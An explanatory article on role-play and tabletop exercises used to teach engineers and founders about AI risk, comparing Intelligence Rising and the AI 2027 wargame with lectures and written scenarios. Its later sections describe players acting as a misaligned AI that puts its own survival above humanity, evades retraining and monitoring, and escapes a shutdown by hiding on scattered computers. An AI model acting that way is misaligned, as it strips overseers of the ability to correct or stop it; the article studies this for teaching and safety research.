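# Role-play and tabletop exercises for teaching engineers and founders about AI risk

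## What these exercises are and how they differ from a lecture or a written scenario

Role-play and tabletop exercises on AI risk are facilitated games in which players make decisions as governments, AI companies or an AI system during a simulated emergency or period of AI development. Researchers, charities and think tanks run them for engineers, company founders, students and officials, partly to explore how advanced AI might affect the world and partly to teach people about its dangers. It is an open question whether an afternoon of play teaches a technical person more than a lecture or a written scenario would, and which wrong lessons it teaches.

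In one design, which Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), eight players sit down in four pairs. One pair plays the US president and secretary of defense, and another plays their Chinese counterparts. The other two pairs play the chief executive and the head of the AI lab at Alphabet and at Tencent. Each player reads a sheet about the character and the organisation. The facilitator, who runs the game and describes the state of its world, tells everyone to pursue the role's goals and to be realistic without being timid. (In earlier, looser versions the rule of thumb was that one action in ten should be a move the player thinks only 10% likely.)

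In each turn, the players bargain with each other and commit to public or secret actions, such as treaties, new regulations or espionage. They also assign a limited stock of AI talent to research projects, and dice decide whether the research succeeds. The facilitator rules on everything else and announces the new state of the world, and the next turn starts a year or two later. In the debrief at the end, the facilitator reveals what the players kept from each other, and the players judge how far they got towards their goals, say what surprised them and object to rulings they thought wrong. One early three-player game in Cambridge finished in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing a small city on Mars. There were also reports that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can), and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged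 from 25% to 75%.

### The formats

Organisers use the names of the formats loosely. In emergency planning, a tabletop exercise is an informal meeting where an emergency team talks through its roles and responses, according to the EA Forum's entry *Tabletop exercises*. The AI versions usually add rivals and consequences. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sorts wargames by length and by adjudication (deciding whether a player's action succeeds and what follows from it). The table uses this scheme and adds the megagame.

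| Format | Usual length | Players | Who or what decides outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion exercise | One to two hours, sometimes a day | One group, or several side by side | Nobody, or a script written in advance |
| Tabletop exercise | A few hours | About 4 to 20 | One facilitator, by judgement, sometimes with dice or a scoring matrix |
| Structured wargame | Often several days | Varies widely | Detailed rules and a separate team of adjudicators |
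| Megagame | Often most of a day | Dozens, in many teams | Several facilitators at once |

In a discussion exercise (Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a decision game), the facilitator reads out a situation and asks people what they would do and why. The answers have no consequences within the exercise. The full-day session behind *AI National Security Scenarios* was close to this type. The Canadian think tank CIGI held it with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and officials, academics and business people worked in breakout groups. A full-scale wargame, at the other end of the range, can take a year to plan and needs note-takers and adjudicators as well as players. Most AI exercises are tabletop exercises, though some conference sessions have drawn 20 to 60 people, which is megagame size.

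For teaching, adjudication matters more than length. Unlike players in a discussion exercise, players in a tabletop exercise find out whether their decision was a good one, but the answer comes from the facilitator.

### A written scenario, and the ideas the games depend on

A written scenario tells the same kind of story without players. The best-known one is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings after OpenBrain builds an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Its plot depends on three ideas that nearly all the games share.

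One is AI that speeds up AI research. OpenBrain builds its models above all to help its own researchers, and the scenario tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better models raise the multiplier, which brings still better models sooner. Something like this is now under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed-up due to AI at about 1.7 in November 2026, based on estimates of Anthropic's progress by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic's total speed-up, from all causes, was about twofold but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

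The loop increases the race dynamic, the pressure on rivals to develop AI faster and less carefully for fear of falling behind. DeepCent starts about six months behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain's research is also accelerating, that gap can become permanent, which gives China a strong reason to steal OpenBrain's model and OpenBrain a strong reason not to pause.

Safety might require a pause, because the model could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenBrain trains the model on written rules and goals but cannot look inside it to confirm that the training worked. A model committed to honesty would give the same test answers as one that is honest only where evaluators can check. The two endings differ in how OpenBrain handles this problem. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, recounts the slowdown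 ending, in which OpenBrain learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. In the race ending, the company keeps going and people lose control.

About 25 tabletop exercises informed the written scenario *AI 2027*, and the group's own exercise now starts partway through the story. The host of one public session, Meetup's *AI Endgame Simulation Game*, asked people to spend at least ten minutes with the scenario at home, then continued it as a game at ten minutes per simulated month. Someone who reads the scenario and then plays the game encounters the same assumptions twice, and could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

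### Lecture, scenario and game compared

The most obvious difference is that participants in an exercise make the choices. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to think about AI's future, separates methods with a passive audience from those in which the audience takes an active part. A lecturer chooses the argument in advance, and readers of the written scenario *AI 2027* can pick which ending to read but can't change either one. Players in an exercise have to decide what to do, usually with little time and before they learn what their rivals have done.

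At a lecture, feedback comes during question time, if at all. Readers of a written scenario can write in, and the AI Futures Project has offered $100 for each error found and at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast. In a game, feedback arrives within minutes from both the other players and the facilitator, and the two deserve different amounts of trust. If a player breaks an agreement and the other teams retaliate, the player has seen how real people react, even if actual governments might have reacted otherwise. If the facilitator announces that a rushed model has turned out to be unsafe, that is one person's opinion, but the players have to treat it as fact. An engineer can ask a lecturer for the evidence behind a similar opinion, but asking in the middle of a game tends to hold everybody up.

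Games also take up a lot of people's time. The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and 8 to 14 people, according to its *About Us* page, or 32 to 56 hours of participants' time, not counting the facilitator's. The three facilitators whose experience Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected ran 43 games in about four years. At the group sizes they give, that is roughly 400 to 750 players, and one popular lecture can reach as many people in an evening. A good written scenario takes a lot of work to produce (more than 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027*) but almost no extra work to reach each additional reader.

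A written scenario is much easier to check against events than an exercise is. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, so in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, could estimate that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their figure was nearer 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard coding test would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the AI Futures Project's grading gives the real figure as 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast. By November 2026, the AI-driven acceleration of research appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimates are right. Forecasters may grade their own work leniently, but anyone can redo the grading from the published text.

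Assumptions are easier to inspect on paper as well. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios with ten endings, and each scenario has a section on its assumptions. The claims in a game are mostly spoken and specific to that session, and facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of those 43 games. If a player picks up a false belief about how export controls work, for example, the debrief is the only chance to catch it, because the player has no text to check later. A lecture with slides and references falls somewhere between a written scenario and a game.

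Scenarios can mislead, since a reader remembers one vivid path and forgets the uncertainty around it. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes to *AI 2027* that 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, while the forecasters' median dates ran from 2028 to 2035. They first put this in a footnote and later moved it to the foreword to make their views clearer.

### When a role-play is worth the trouble

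Avin and colleagues give five conditions that make a subject suitable for these exercises. Three come from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors, those actors' options are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two, from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, are that large changes are expected and that the decision makers are in conflict. When changes are small, a forecaster can extrapolate. Conflict pushes players towards moves that one expert thinking alone would miss.

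A race between AI companies and their governments meets all five conditions, but many other AI risk topics that an engineer might want to learn about do not. For example, how training shapes a model's goals and why a test can fail to detect deception have little to do with rivals bargaining, so a lecture with a worked example seems better suited to them. The conditions also come from work on studying and forecasting decisions, so an exercise on a subject that meets all five may still teach the players nothing lasting.

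### What engineers and founders bring

Organisers want engineers and founders to take part. Engineers know what current models can do and where they fail, which keeps the technical moves in a game plausible. Founders and senior engineers also influence what gets built, how much testing it gets and when it ships. Intelligence Rising grew out of the Oxford and Cambridge role-plays, and its briefing slides, titled *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players they were invited for their background in developing or regulating AI. At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed included someone who was an expert in the field or training to become one.

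Technical people often don't know how governments decide, including which agency has the power to act, who else must agree and how long it takes. The evidence for this is thin, and some of it suggests otherwise. Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but not of what technology chief executives or heads of AI labs care about and can do. Their players were a mixed group, though, and having a rough idea of what a president wants is very different from knowing what the courts and the civil service will allow. In a room full of engineers, the people playing the government may be confident and wrong, and there may be nobody present who has worked in government. Mixing the players helps. The AI Futures Project has included congressional staffers and journalists as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

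### Where the games came from

These exercises come from military wargames, which Prussian officers were using to learn strategy by the late 18th century and the British army took up in the 19th. By the 1960s analysts were using them to simulate nuclear catastrophes, and businesses later adapted them to market competition. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and tried to persuade another person to release it. The first role-play about AI strategy followed in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried one with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. It had three players and, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". Avin and others kept running free-form versions for two years, and in 2019 a larger group turned them into a structured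 game.

### Four positions

There is no known controlled trial of such an exercise on AI risk, so enthusiasts and sceptics argue mainly from reports by organisers and players, and from research on other subjects. They hold four main positions.

- The designers of Intelligence Rising think that people come to understand an AI race by playing the rivals in it.
- The AI Futures Project prefers to play out a single detailed forecast, with a person in the role of the AI, so that misalignment becomes something the other players have to deal with.
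- Others want to rehearse a specific emergency, as the think tank RAND did in the 26 games that Sytsma (2026) describes in *Infinite Potential*, and as AI executives are doing in private, according to Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026).
- Sceptics answer that players mostly absorb the designer's assumptions, a worry close to the complaint of Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, that news media treat a scenario as evidence of the threat it describes.

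## The case for learning by playing rivals in an AI race

Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, who designed Intelligence Rising with several collaborators, think people understand race dynamics better after experiencing them than after only reading about them. In their game, a player who starts out in favour of cooperation may be hiding a research project from an ally two hours later.

The argument starts from experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, which Avin and colleagues cite. Both experts and novices did very badly at predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide when they only tried to imagine each party's position. When people took on the roles and dealt with each other, their decisions predicted the real ones much better. Avin and colleagues suggest that nobody, however expert, can work out alone how several people with clashing goals will react to each other.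 If so, a lecture on race dynamics has the same weakness, because listeners still have to imagine the reactions. But the experiments measured how well groups predict, and a group can predict well without its members learning anything they could use later.

Avin and colleagues also cite a 1961 study in which Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people identical data and got very different forecasts depending on the role each person was acting out. Avin and colleagues conclude that role-plays need large and varied groups. The result also suggests how a game might teach something that an article can't. An engineer playing a chief executive may notice that the safety evidence has started to look more reassuring than it did before the game.

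Years of running the game led Gruetzemacher and colleagues to believe that information and lobbying will not do enough to change how real governments and AI developers behave, and that their incentives have to change. A player who knew all about the danger and raced anyway has some first-hand evidence for this view.

The designers want to persuade people as well as inform them. The first aim on CSER's page about the game is to make "radically transformative" AI and its risks feel more plausible. The term means AI that changes life as much as farming or the steam engine did. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher hoped that members of the Trump administration would play the game and come to see that developing AI responsibly requires coordination. Having a lesson in mind is normal in teaching, but an outside check is useful when designers report that players have learned it.

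### How a game works

Like the eight-player design, the standard game has two government teams and two company teams, usually of two or three people each. The company pairs have included Alphabet and Tencent, and Microsoft and Baidu. According to Axios, newer line-ups include companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek. In the early years, the designers tried many other roles, from advocacy groups to the United Nations, but found that players who neither did advanced AI research nor governed the people doing it had few moves and rarely affected the outcome.

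Each team has a stock of AI talent and scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion, talent and legislation), cyber power and budget. All the teams share a score for global stability. They play four to six rounds of about half an hour, each representing two years.

After negotiating, each team picks two policy actions, at least one of them public, without knowing what the others have picked. It must also assign all of its AI talent to research, openly or in secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at the same time, rolling six-sided dice where the result is uncertain. The facilitator tells each team privately how its secret moves went and updates the scores.

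The designers limited teams to two actions a round to make attention scarce. A US team that spends one action on an election and the other on Taiwan has no action left for AI regulation that round. Elections happen every second round, and the facilitator decides them by rolling a die and adjusting for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of the available AI advances and their prerequisites. Early advances bring immediate benefits. A first-level general language model, for example, gives its developer an extra unit of talent. It also unlocks a text-completion product, which increases the budget, and automated propaganda, which increases soft power. Safety research is on the same tree and uses the same talent, so a company that does more of it falls behind on everything else. At the top of the tree are two kinds of transformative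 AI. AGI, in this game, means an AI agent that pursues goals. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) are a wide range of AI services that together can do as much as AGI, with no single agent in charge.

The briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give two ways to win. A team can safely develop AGI or CAIS, or it can get one of its four scores 3 points above the next highest and keep that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures. Being careful is therefore not enough to win, even though one reckless team can make all four lose.

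After teams sign a treaty, an optional rule has the facilitator ask each one in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams put real effort into verification, so players who rushed through the inspection clauses learn why they matter.

### What the dice do to the players

In the 2019 version of the game, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each die has a one-in-six chance of success and that a single success is enough. A company with four dice on a project fails only if all four fail, which has a probability of (5/6)⁴, or about 48%. It therefore succeeds about 52% of the time, and so does a rival with four dice of its own. If the company now poaches one unit of talent from the rival, its chance rises to 60% and the rival's drops to 42%. One hire has turned an even contest into a clear lead, which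 may be part of the reason why players put so much effort into recruiting. (The briefing slides for the online game count a 5 or a 6 as a success. At those odds, four dice would give at least one success about 80% of the time.)

More than one team often reaches transformative AI on the final turn, and each rolls separately to find out whether its system is safe. The game ends badly if any of these systems is unsafe. Suppose three teams deploy, each system is safe with probability 0.8 (again an illustrative number), and the rolls are independent. All three are safe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance of a bad ending is about 49%, even though each team sees only a 20% risk in its own system.

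If two teams deploy, each with an 80% chance of doing so safely, and the third holds back, the chance of a good ending is 64%. Deploying gives the third team a chance to win, but at the same 80% it lowers the chance of a good ending for everyone by 13 percentage points. Working harder on its own safety doesn't help much, because raising its own chance to 95% while the others stay at 80% only brings the joint chance to 61%. If the three teams share their safety research and all reach 95%, the joint chance rises to 86%.

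An engineer could do these sums in a few minutes without playing. The designers' claim is about what it's like to be in a room where people who understand the sums roll the dice anyway. In their 43 games, no team delayed deployment at that point over safety. The sums also assume independence, which an engineer should question, because real AI systems built in similar ways would probably share flaws and so fail together more often. That would put the joint figure somewhere between 51% and 80%.

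### An agreement that fell apart

In one online game, the US team spent six simulated years on a treaty under which all four teams gave up most capabilities research and concentrated on safety. Meanwhile, China was building a lead in cyber power that brought it close to winning. To stop that, one of the American players agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, which breached the treaty. Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

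The American player wrote afterwards that the crucial window had lasted about two minutes, and that they had never before had a gut sense of how a mistake like this could end in disaster. The designers hope players will learn this kind of lesson. The same player also complained that one team could win or everybody could lose, but the teams could not all win together, and admitted to playing along for the sake of a fun, competitive game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves call the game implicitly zero-sum, so some of what felt like an insight into geopolitics was a reaction to the scoring.

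### From free-form play to fixed rules

The early games had no victory conditions, and hardly any rules.

| Version | Roles | AI research | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form, 2017 to 2019 | Chosen by the players or the facilitator | Whatever players propose, judged by the facilitator | Usually when transformative AI arrives |
| Tabletop, from late 2019 | Four fixed teams | A branching technology tree | No formal victory conditions |
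| Online, from April 2020 | Four fixed teams | Two lanes, each with rising levels | Formal victory and collective-loss conditions |

The free-form games depended entirely on the facilitator's understanding of the world. The 2019 version put some of that understanding into rules, but players found the number of research options overwhelming, and some chose at random or took the first target that looked good enough. For the online version, which ran on Google Slides and Discord, the designers reduced the research tree to two tracks. One covers AI that models language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. They also added "concerns", harmful side effects of AI products that players can spend actions to reduce.

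These changes made sessions more alike and easier for less expert facilitators to run, but they also narrowed the range of topics. Players in the free-form games had explored religion, new social movements and the environment, whereas the later games stay close to competition between the United States and China. CSER still lists a free-form version, one of five, for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

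The facilitators found people more engaged and inventive in person than online, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tend to lose interest or start answering emails. A full game takes four to five hours, which is most of a founder's working day. A cut-down version takes about three, and Gruetzemacher said that attempts to shorten it further had failed.

The designers are still changing their games. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" drawing on research into how to govern advanced AI. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity set up to run Intelligence Rising, has since moved on to new subjects. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science, which the charity presented in June with Google DeepMind and the UK research agency ARIA.

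### Who played the 43 games

The main evidence for the designers' view comes from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Existing groups organised 38 of the games for their own members: seven were for think tanks and other non-profits, seven for university courses, six for student groups, six for non-academic training courses, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurers and three in a mixed category. The other five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care a lot about AI risk already. Nearly half of the 43 games were in the UK.

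These players knew far more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, most of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. That makes the study more relevant to engineers than a study of ordinary students would be. But only four sessions were for AI companies, and the study does not list founders as a group. Most of the groups also came through word of mouth, so people who already took the subject seriously were more likely to take part.

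Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied the facilitators' recollections of these games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the existing notes on their own sessions. The facilitators then separately answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. In a session led by Saeri, they put their answers on virtual sticky notes and grouped them. The recurring storylines fell into 12 clusters.

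The facilitators sensibly wrote their answers separately, so that the most confident person couldn't set the list. But their three accounts weren't independent, because they had designed the game together and traded lessons for years. Most of the patterns are also described with words like "often" or "in quite a few games" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether a pattern turned up in 15 games or 35.

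### What kept happening

In most games, players used underhand tactics in private and condemned them in public. In a typical case, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty to hold back capabilities research until the safety work was complete, then carried on in secret. One of the most frequent events was the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or research secrets. Teams that had neglected security often discovered the theft near the end of the game, when a rival suddenly had everything they had built.

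The company teams spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their talent into capabilities. Near the end of a game, they either rushed to do the missing safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. When all research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed.

Agreements to slow down were rare, and usually at least one team with significant research resources cheated on them. Many games ended in hurried negotiations that satisfied nobody. In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Military conflict never improved the ending. The facilitators noticed that an arms build-up was often less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, possibly because teams can't see cyber power growing as they can see arms.

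Taiwan came up often because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips. In around a third of the more recent games, competition over computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. This set American companies back but tended to slow AI progress rather than stop it.

In the games that went well, states usually started building trust early, and their agreements included serious verification. Pausing before AGI or CAIS also helped, although the facilitators concede that this may be less realistic. At least one team advocated for AI safety in almost every game, but one advocate was not enough to secure a good ending.

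Some of these patterns are less informative than others because they follow quite directly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Government teams nearly always reacted too late, and in a typical game global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The facilitators also report that nationalising an AI company is easier in China than in the United States. This is largely a result of the rules too, because when a US team tries it, the facilitator adds extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts.

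The deception seems more telling, because the rules allow secret moves and reward winning but don't require anyone to sign a treaty and then break it. A player who does this learns something about how they behave under pressure, even if real chief executives would have behaved better.

### What the facilitators think players learned

The facilitators were surprised by how much players' beliefs could change. Many professionals hesitate to discuss transformative AI at work because it sounds too speculative, but after a few hours of acting as though it were coming, they found it a more normal subject. The facilitators think role-play often conveys how large and fast the changes from AI could be better than abstract discussion does.

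They also report that players became humbler about strategy after watching other teams wreck their plans. Many arrived with fairly confident views on how AI would progress and left with more respect for the uncertainty. Players also saw that good intentions don't guarantee a good outcome, paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power, and had more sympathy for the constraints on people they might otherwise have treated as villains.

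All of these findings are facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after games. The facilitators acknowledge this and have promised a separate evaluation based on surveys and interviews. Some of the changes they describe could fade within days. For instance, players tended to start with worries about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and to move on to catastrophic risks as the game advanced. But the technology in the game also advances, at a deliberately fast pace, so players in the fifth round have little choice but to talk about catastrophe. Their talk during the game therefore doesn't show what they would choose to worry about a week later.

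Players often objected to storylines in which a single company became rich enough to control the future. The facilitators discuss this objection under the heading of misconceptions and cite the East India Company as a precedent. But they acknowledge that the players may have been right about how markets work.

In the game, players with a background in AI often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while people from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as an argument for bringing the disciplines together. It may also matter for how roles are assigned. An engineer who runs the AI lab can spend four hours on the technology tree, which is the part of the problem they would have thought about anyway. They would probably learn more about the other parts on a government team.

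It is less clear how much playing rivals would teach them about actual governments. The players, mostly Europeans and Americans, were more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones, but the facilitators doubt that the more confident portrayals were more accurate. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. Still, the portrayals seem to have influenced the facilitators, who watched the most games. Players tended to make China at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Over the years, partly from watching Westerners guess how Chinese officials would behave, the facilitators grew more accepting of the idea that China might win the race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states.

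## The case for playing out one detailed forecast, with a person as the AI

In Intelligence Rising, the teams build AI, and a roll of the dice at the end determines whether it is safe. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player plays the AI and pursues its goals for the whole game, so the people playing the president and the chief executives have to work out whether to trust it. The exercise takes the pace of AI progress from the group's own forecast, *AI 2027*, and leaves most other things to the players.

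### How the exercise runs

The game starts in April 2027 of the written scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best engineers. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy, and research is accelerating on both sides. According to the AI Futures Project, this is the last point in the story that is even close to a robust prediction. Until then, the group thinks, governments are unlikely to intervene much, and no AI company is likely to have enough security to stop China. After that, governments will consider extreme moves, and the players decide what happens.

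*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the group's appeal for a developer, lists roles including the US president, China and the head of the leading AI company. Other roles vary; one session included a chief of staff to the president and a single person representing the whole AI safety field. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, whereas half an hour of Intelligence Rising covers two years. Players can therefore argue about whether to switch off a particular model this spring, a decision too detailed for a single turn of Intelligence Rising.

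The exercise has very few rules. Before publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project described the exercise as a matrix game, a free-form wargame in which players say what their actor would do and what effect they think it would have. If somebody disagrees, everyone steps out of character for a short discussion, and then the facilitators rule. That discussion may be among the most useful parts for a technical group, because a security engineer can explain why a theft would or wouldn't work. But one player who had also tried a shorter game wished that both games relied less on the game master's hurried rulings.

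Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned. In some games the governments do very little and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

The group has run the exercise more than 30 times with 8 to 14 players a session, which makes more than 240 seats. More than 100 early players gave it an average rating above 8 out of 10. A good rating shows that players were glad they came, but they could rate a session just as highly for being exciting as for being accurate.

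### Why fix the pace of progress?

Technical people can argue about AI timelines for a whole evening. If the organisers set the pace of AI progress in advance, players can spend their four hours on what a president or chief executive would do. Players also share one consistent picture of the technology, and a facilitator who helped write the forecast can answer detailed questions about it. The AI Futures Project accepts that any forecast this specific will be inaccurate, but argues that concrete stories help people reason intuitively about the future.

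The drawback is that players can't find out by playing whether the pace is realistic, although a great deal depends on it. If a few months separate a superhuman coder from superintelligence, there is hardly time to negotiate a treaty or finish a slow piece of safety research. An engineer who expects a chip shortage to slow progress has to save that objection for the debrief. This seems fair in a game about what would happen if the scenario came true. It becomes a problem if players later remember what happened in the game but forget that the scenario was an assumption.

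The pace is also only a default. Players can try to halt AI development, and in at least one game they shut the AI down everywhere they could find it.

More recently, the group has written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. The lead author is Thomas Larsen, a research lead at the AI Futures Project. According to the project's summary, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In a game that starts from a plan like this, players would look for its weak points instead of living through a forecast of trouble. At least one session has already used a similar premise.

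### An afternoon as a misaligned AI

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI in a session with about a dozen people and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. He described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI, in June 2025.

Adler's first job was to roll dice for the AI's values. The dice represent the view, which he shares with the game's designers, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first very powerful ones might or might not have good values. His roll went badly for the humans. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. It became more capable every round, including at training still more powerful AIs.

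This result is more instructive than a villain would have been. An AI with these values has no reason to cause trouble as long as nobody threatens it. But AI companies routinely retrain their models and replace them with better ones, and a company that becomes suspicious of a model will want to do so sooner, so the precautions themselves create the conflict. An engineer who plays this role has to work out what the AI would do to avoid each precaution and whom it would need to win over.

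As the AI gets better at training other AIs, its player faces another awkward choice. If the AI cares about its own survival, the player has to consider whether a more capable successor would share its goals. Developers face the same question about the systems they build, and a player who hesitates over it has understood something about alignment that is hard to get from a definition.

Adler already believed that alignment was unsolved before he played, so the change in thinking he reports in his title can't show what the role would do for an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The dice also have limits as a teaching device, because the odds reflect the designers' judgement and someone who plays once sees only one roll. A group that happens to get a trustworthy AI could go home reassured just because of luck.

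### What engineers can learn from the AI's side

People were proposing games of this kind well before *AI 2027*. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* sketched a role-playing game in which the players jointly play a secretly misaligned AI, and the game master plays everyone else: the company that built it, its scientists and the politicians in Washington. The game was meant to get large numbers of people to red-team AI safety, or attack safety plans to find their weaknesses, and especially to stop them believing that humans can always shut an AI down. The organisers might also learn how machine learning researchers and policy specialists expect a crisis to go.

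A team later built a game along these lines, The Treacherous Turn, at AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, mentored the project, and the Nonlinear Library podcast carried his announcement of the game. The game has software that keeps track of time, background events and dice for the game master.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, describes a session in Washington in which the humans tried to stop a rogue AI by unplugging it. The players included well-known AI thinkers and government figures, and the scenario was based on *AI 2027*. The AI went rogue openly, so nobody disputed the danger. The players organised an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but this took them a few simulated months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers,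 and the humans lost.

Anyone who has dealt with a security breach will know that taking the servers offline does nothing about what has already been copied elsewhere. The players also discovered that they had switched off every AI that might have helped them against the one that escaped. The post doesn't settle what they should have done instead, since relying on friendly AIs might mean racing to hand power over to them.

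The last step of the story is weaker because the players assessed the final position instead of acting out what followed. They largely agreed that a hidden AI would probably find some way to defeat the world's governments, possibly one that no human would think of. Many people who worry about AI risk believed this before they played a game. A sceptic at the table could accept everything about the slow shutdown but reject this judgement, and nothing in the session would settle the disagreement.

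### Playing something smarter than yourself

Adler states the main limitation himself: "I'm not actually a superintelligence." He thought his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. If the humans win a game like this, they have beaten a clever person with a few hours to think, which is weak evidence about their chances against something much smarter.

A win for the AI can be more informative. If an ordinary person finds a way around a safeguard, a more capable system could presumably find it too. But this only follows if the facilitator judged the person's plan strictly. To represent superhuman ability, a facilitator has to let some moves succeed that nobody present could explain in detail, and the AI's win then depends partly on how much ability the facilitator decided to grant. An engineer who wants to learn about safeguards needs to know whether the win relied on such moves.

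Designers have proposed several ways to give the AI's players an advantage. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* describes a role-playing game in which they can pause at any moment and talk for as long as they like, which imitates faster thinking. Each time their AI improves itself, they earn a token that lets them undo a move, as though the AI had foreseen that it would go wrong. The game master sends some of the players to another room to represent copies that cannot communicate, and can ban a growing list of words to represent overseers monitoring the AI's thoughts. One reader of a later design proposal suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, because a crowd can handle far more at once than the people in the room. These advantages give the AI more human thinking, or better-informed human thinking, which is probably as close to superhuman thinking as a game with human players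 can get.

The post's other idea, a modification of the strategy video game StarCraft, uses a real gap in ability. Players of similar skill can each build a supercomputer, which brings in a new player from a higher skill level who starts with nothing else. The newcomer may be on the side of the person who summoned them, or may win only if everybody else loses, and only the newcomer knows which. Building alignment research centres first improves the odds that the newcomer is on the summoner's side. The newcomer can't help much unless the summoner lends them troops and workers, but with workers they can build a second supercomputer somewhere else. Tanks parked around the first one in case of betrayal would then be useless, so they are a poor substitute for the research centres, though a tempting one.

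An engineer would learn from this game how hard it is to make use of someone who outplays you, by facing an opponent who really does. But the game has no politics, and the post points out that the scoring is wrong, because in reality nearly any human team's victory would be much better for the other humans than a misaligned AI's.

A person playing the AI brings human habits as well as human limits. One commenter on the post warned that role-playing games tend towards human-like characters and entertaining plots, especially on a subject as unclear as what AGI could do. Players may come to expect a misaligned AI to resemble a scheming colleague, with one will and a long-term plan, and be less prepared for one copy among thousands that misreads a command. Another commenter doubted that a convincingly smarter opponent would be fun, since people don't enjoy losing. If so, organisers who want players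 to come back have a reason to make the AI easier to beat than they think a real one would be.

### The Endgame

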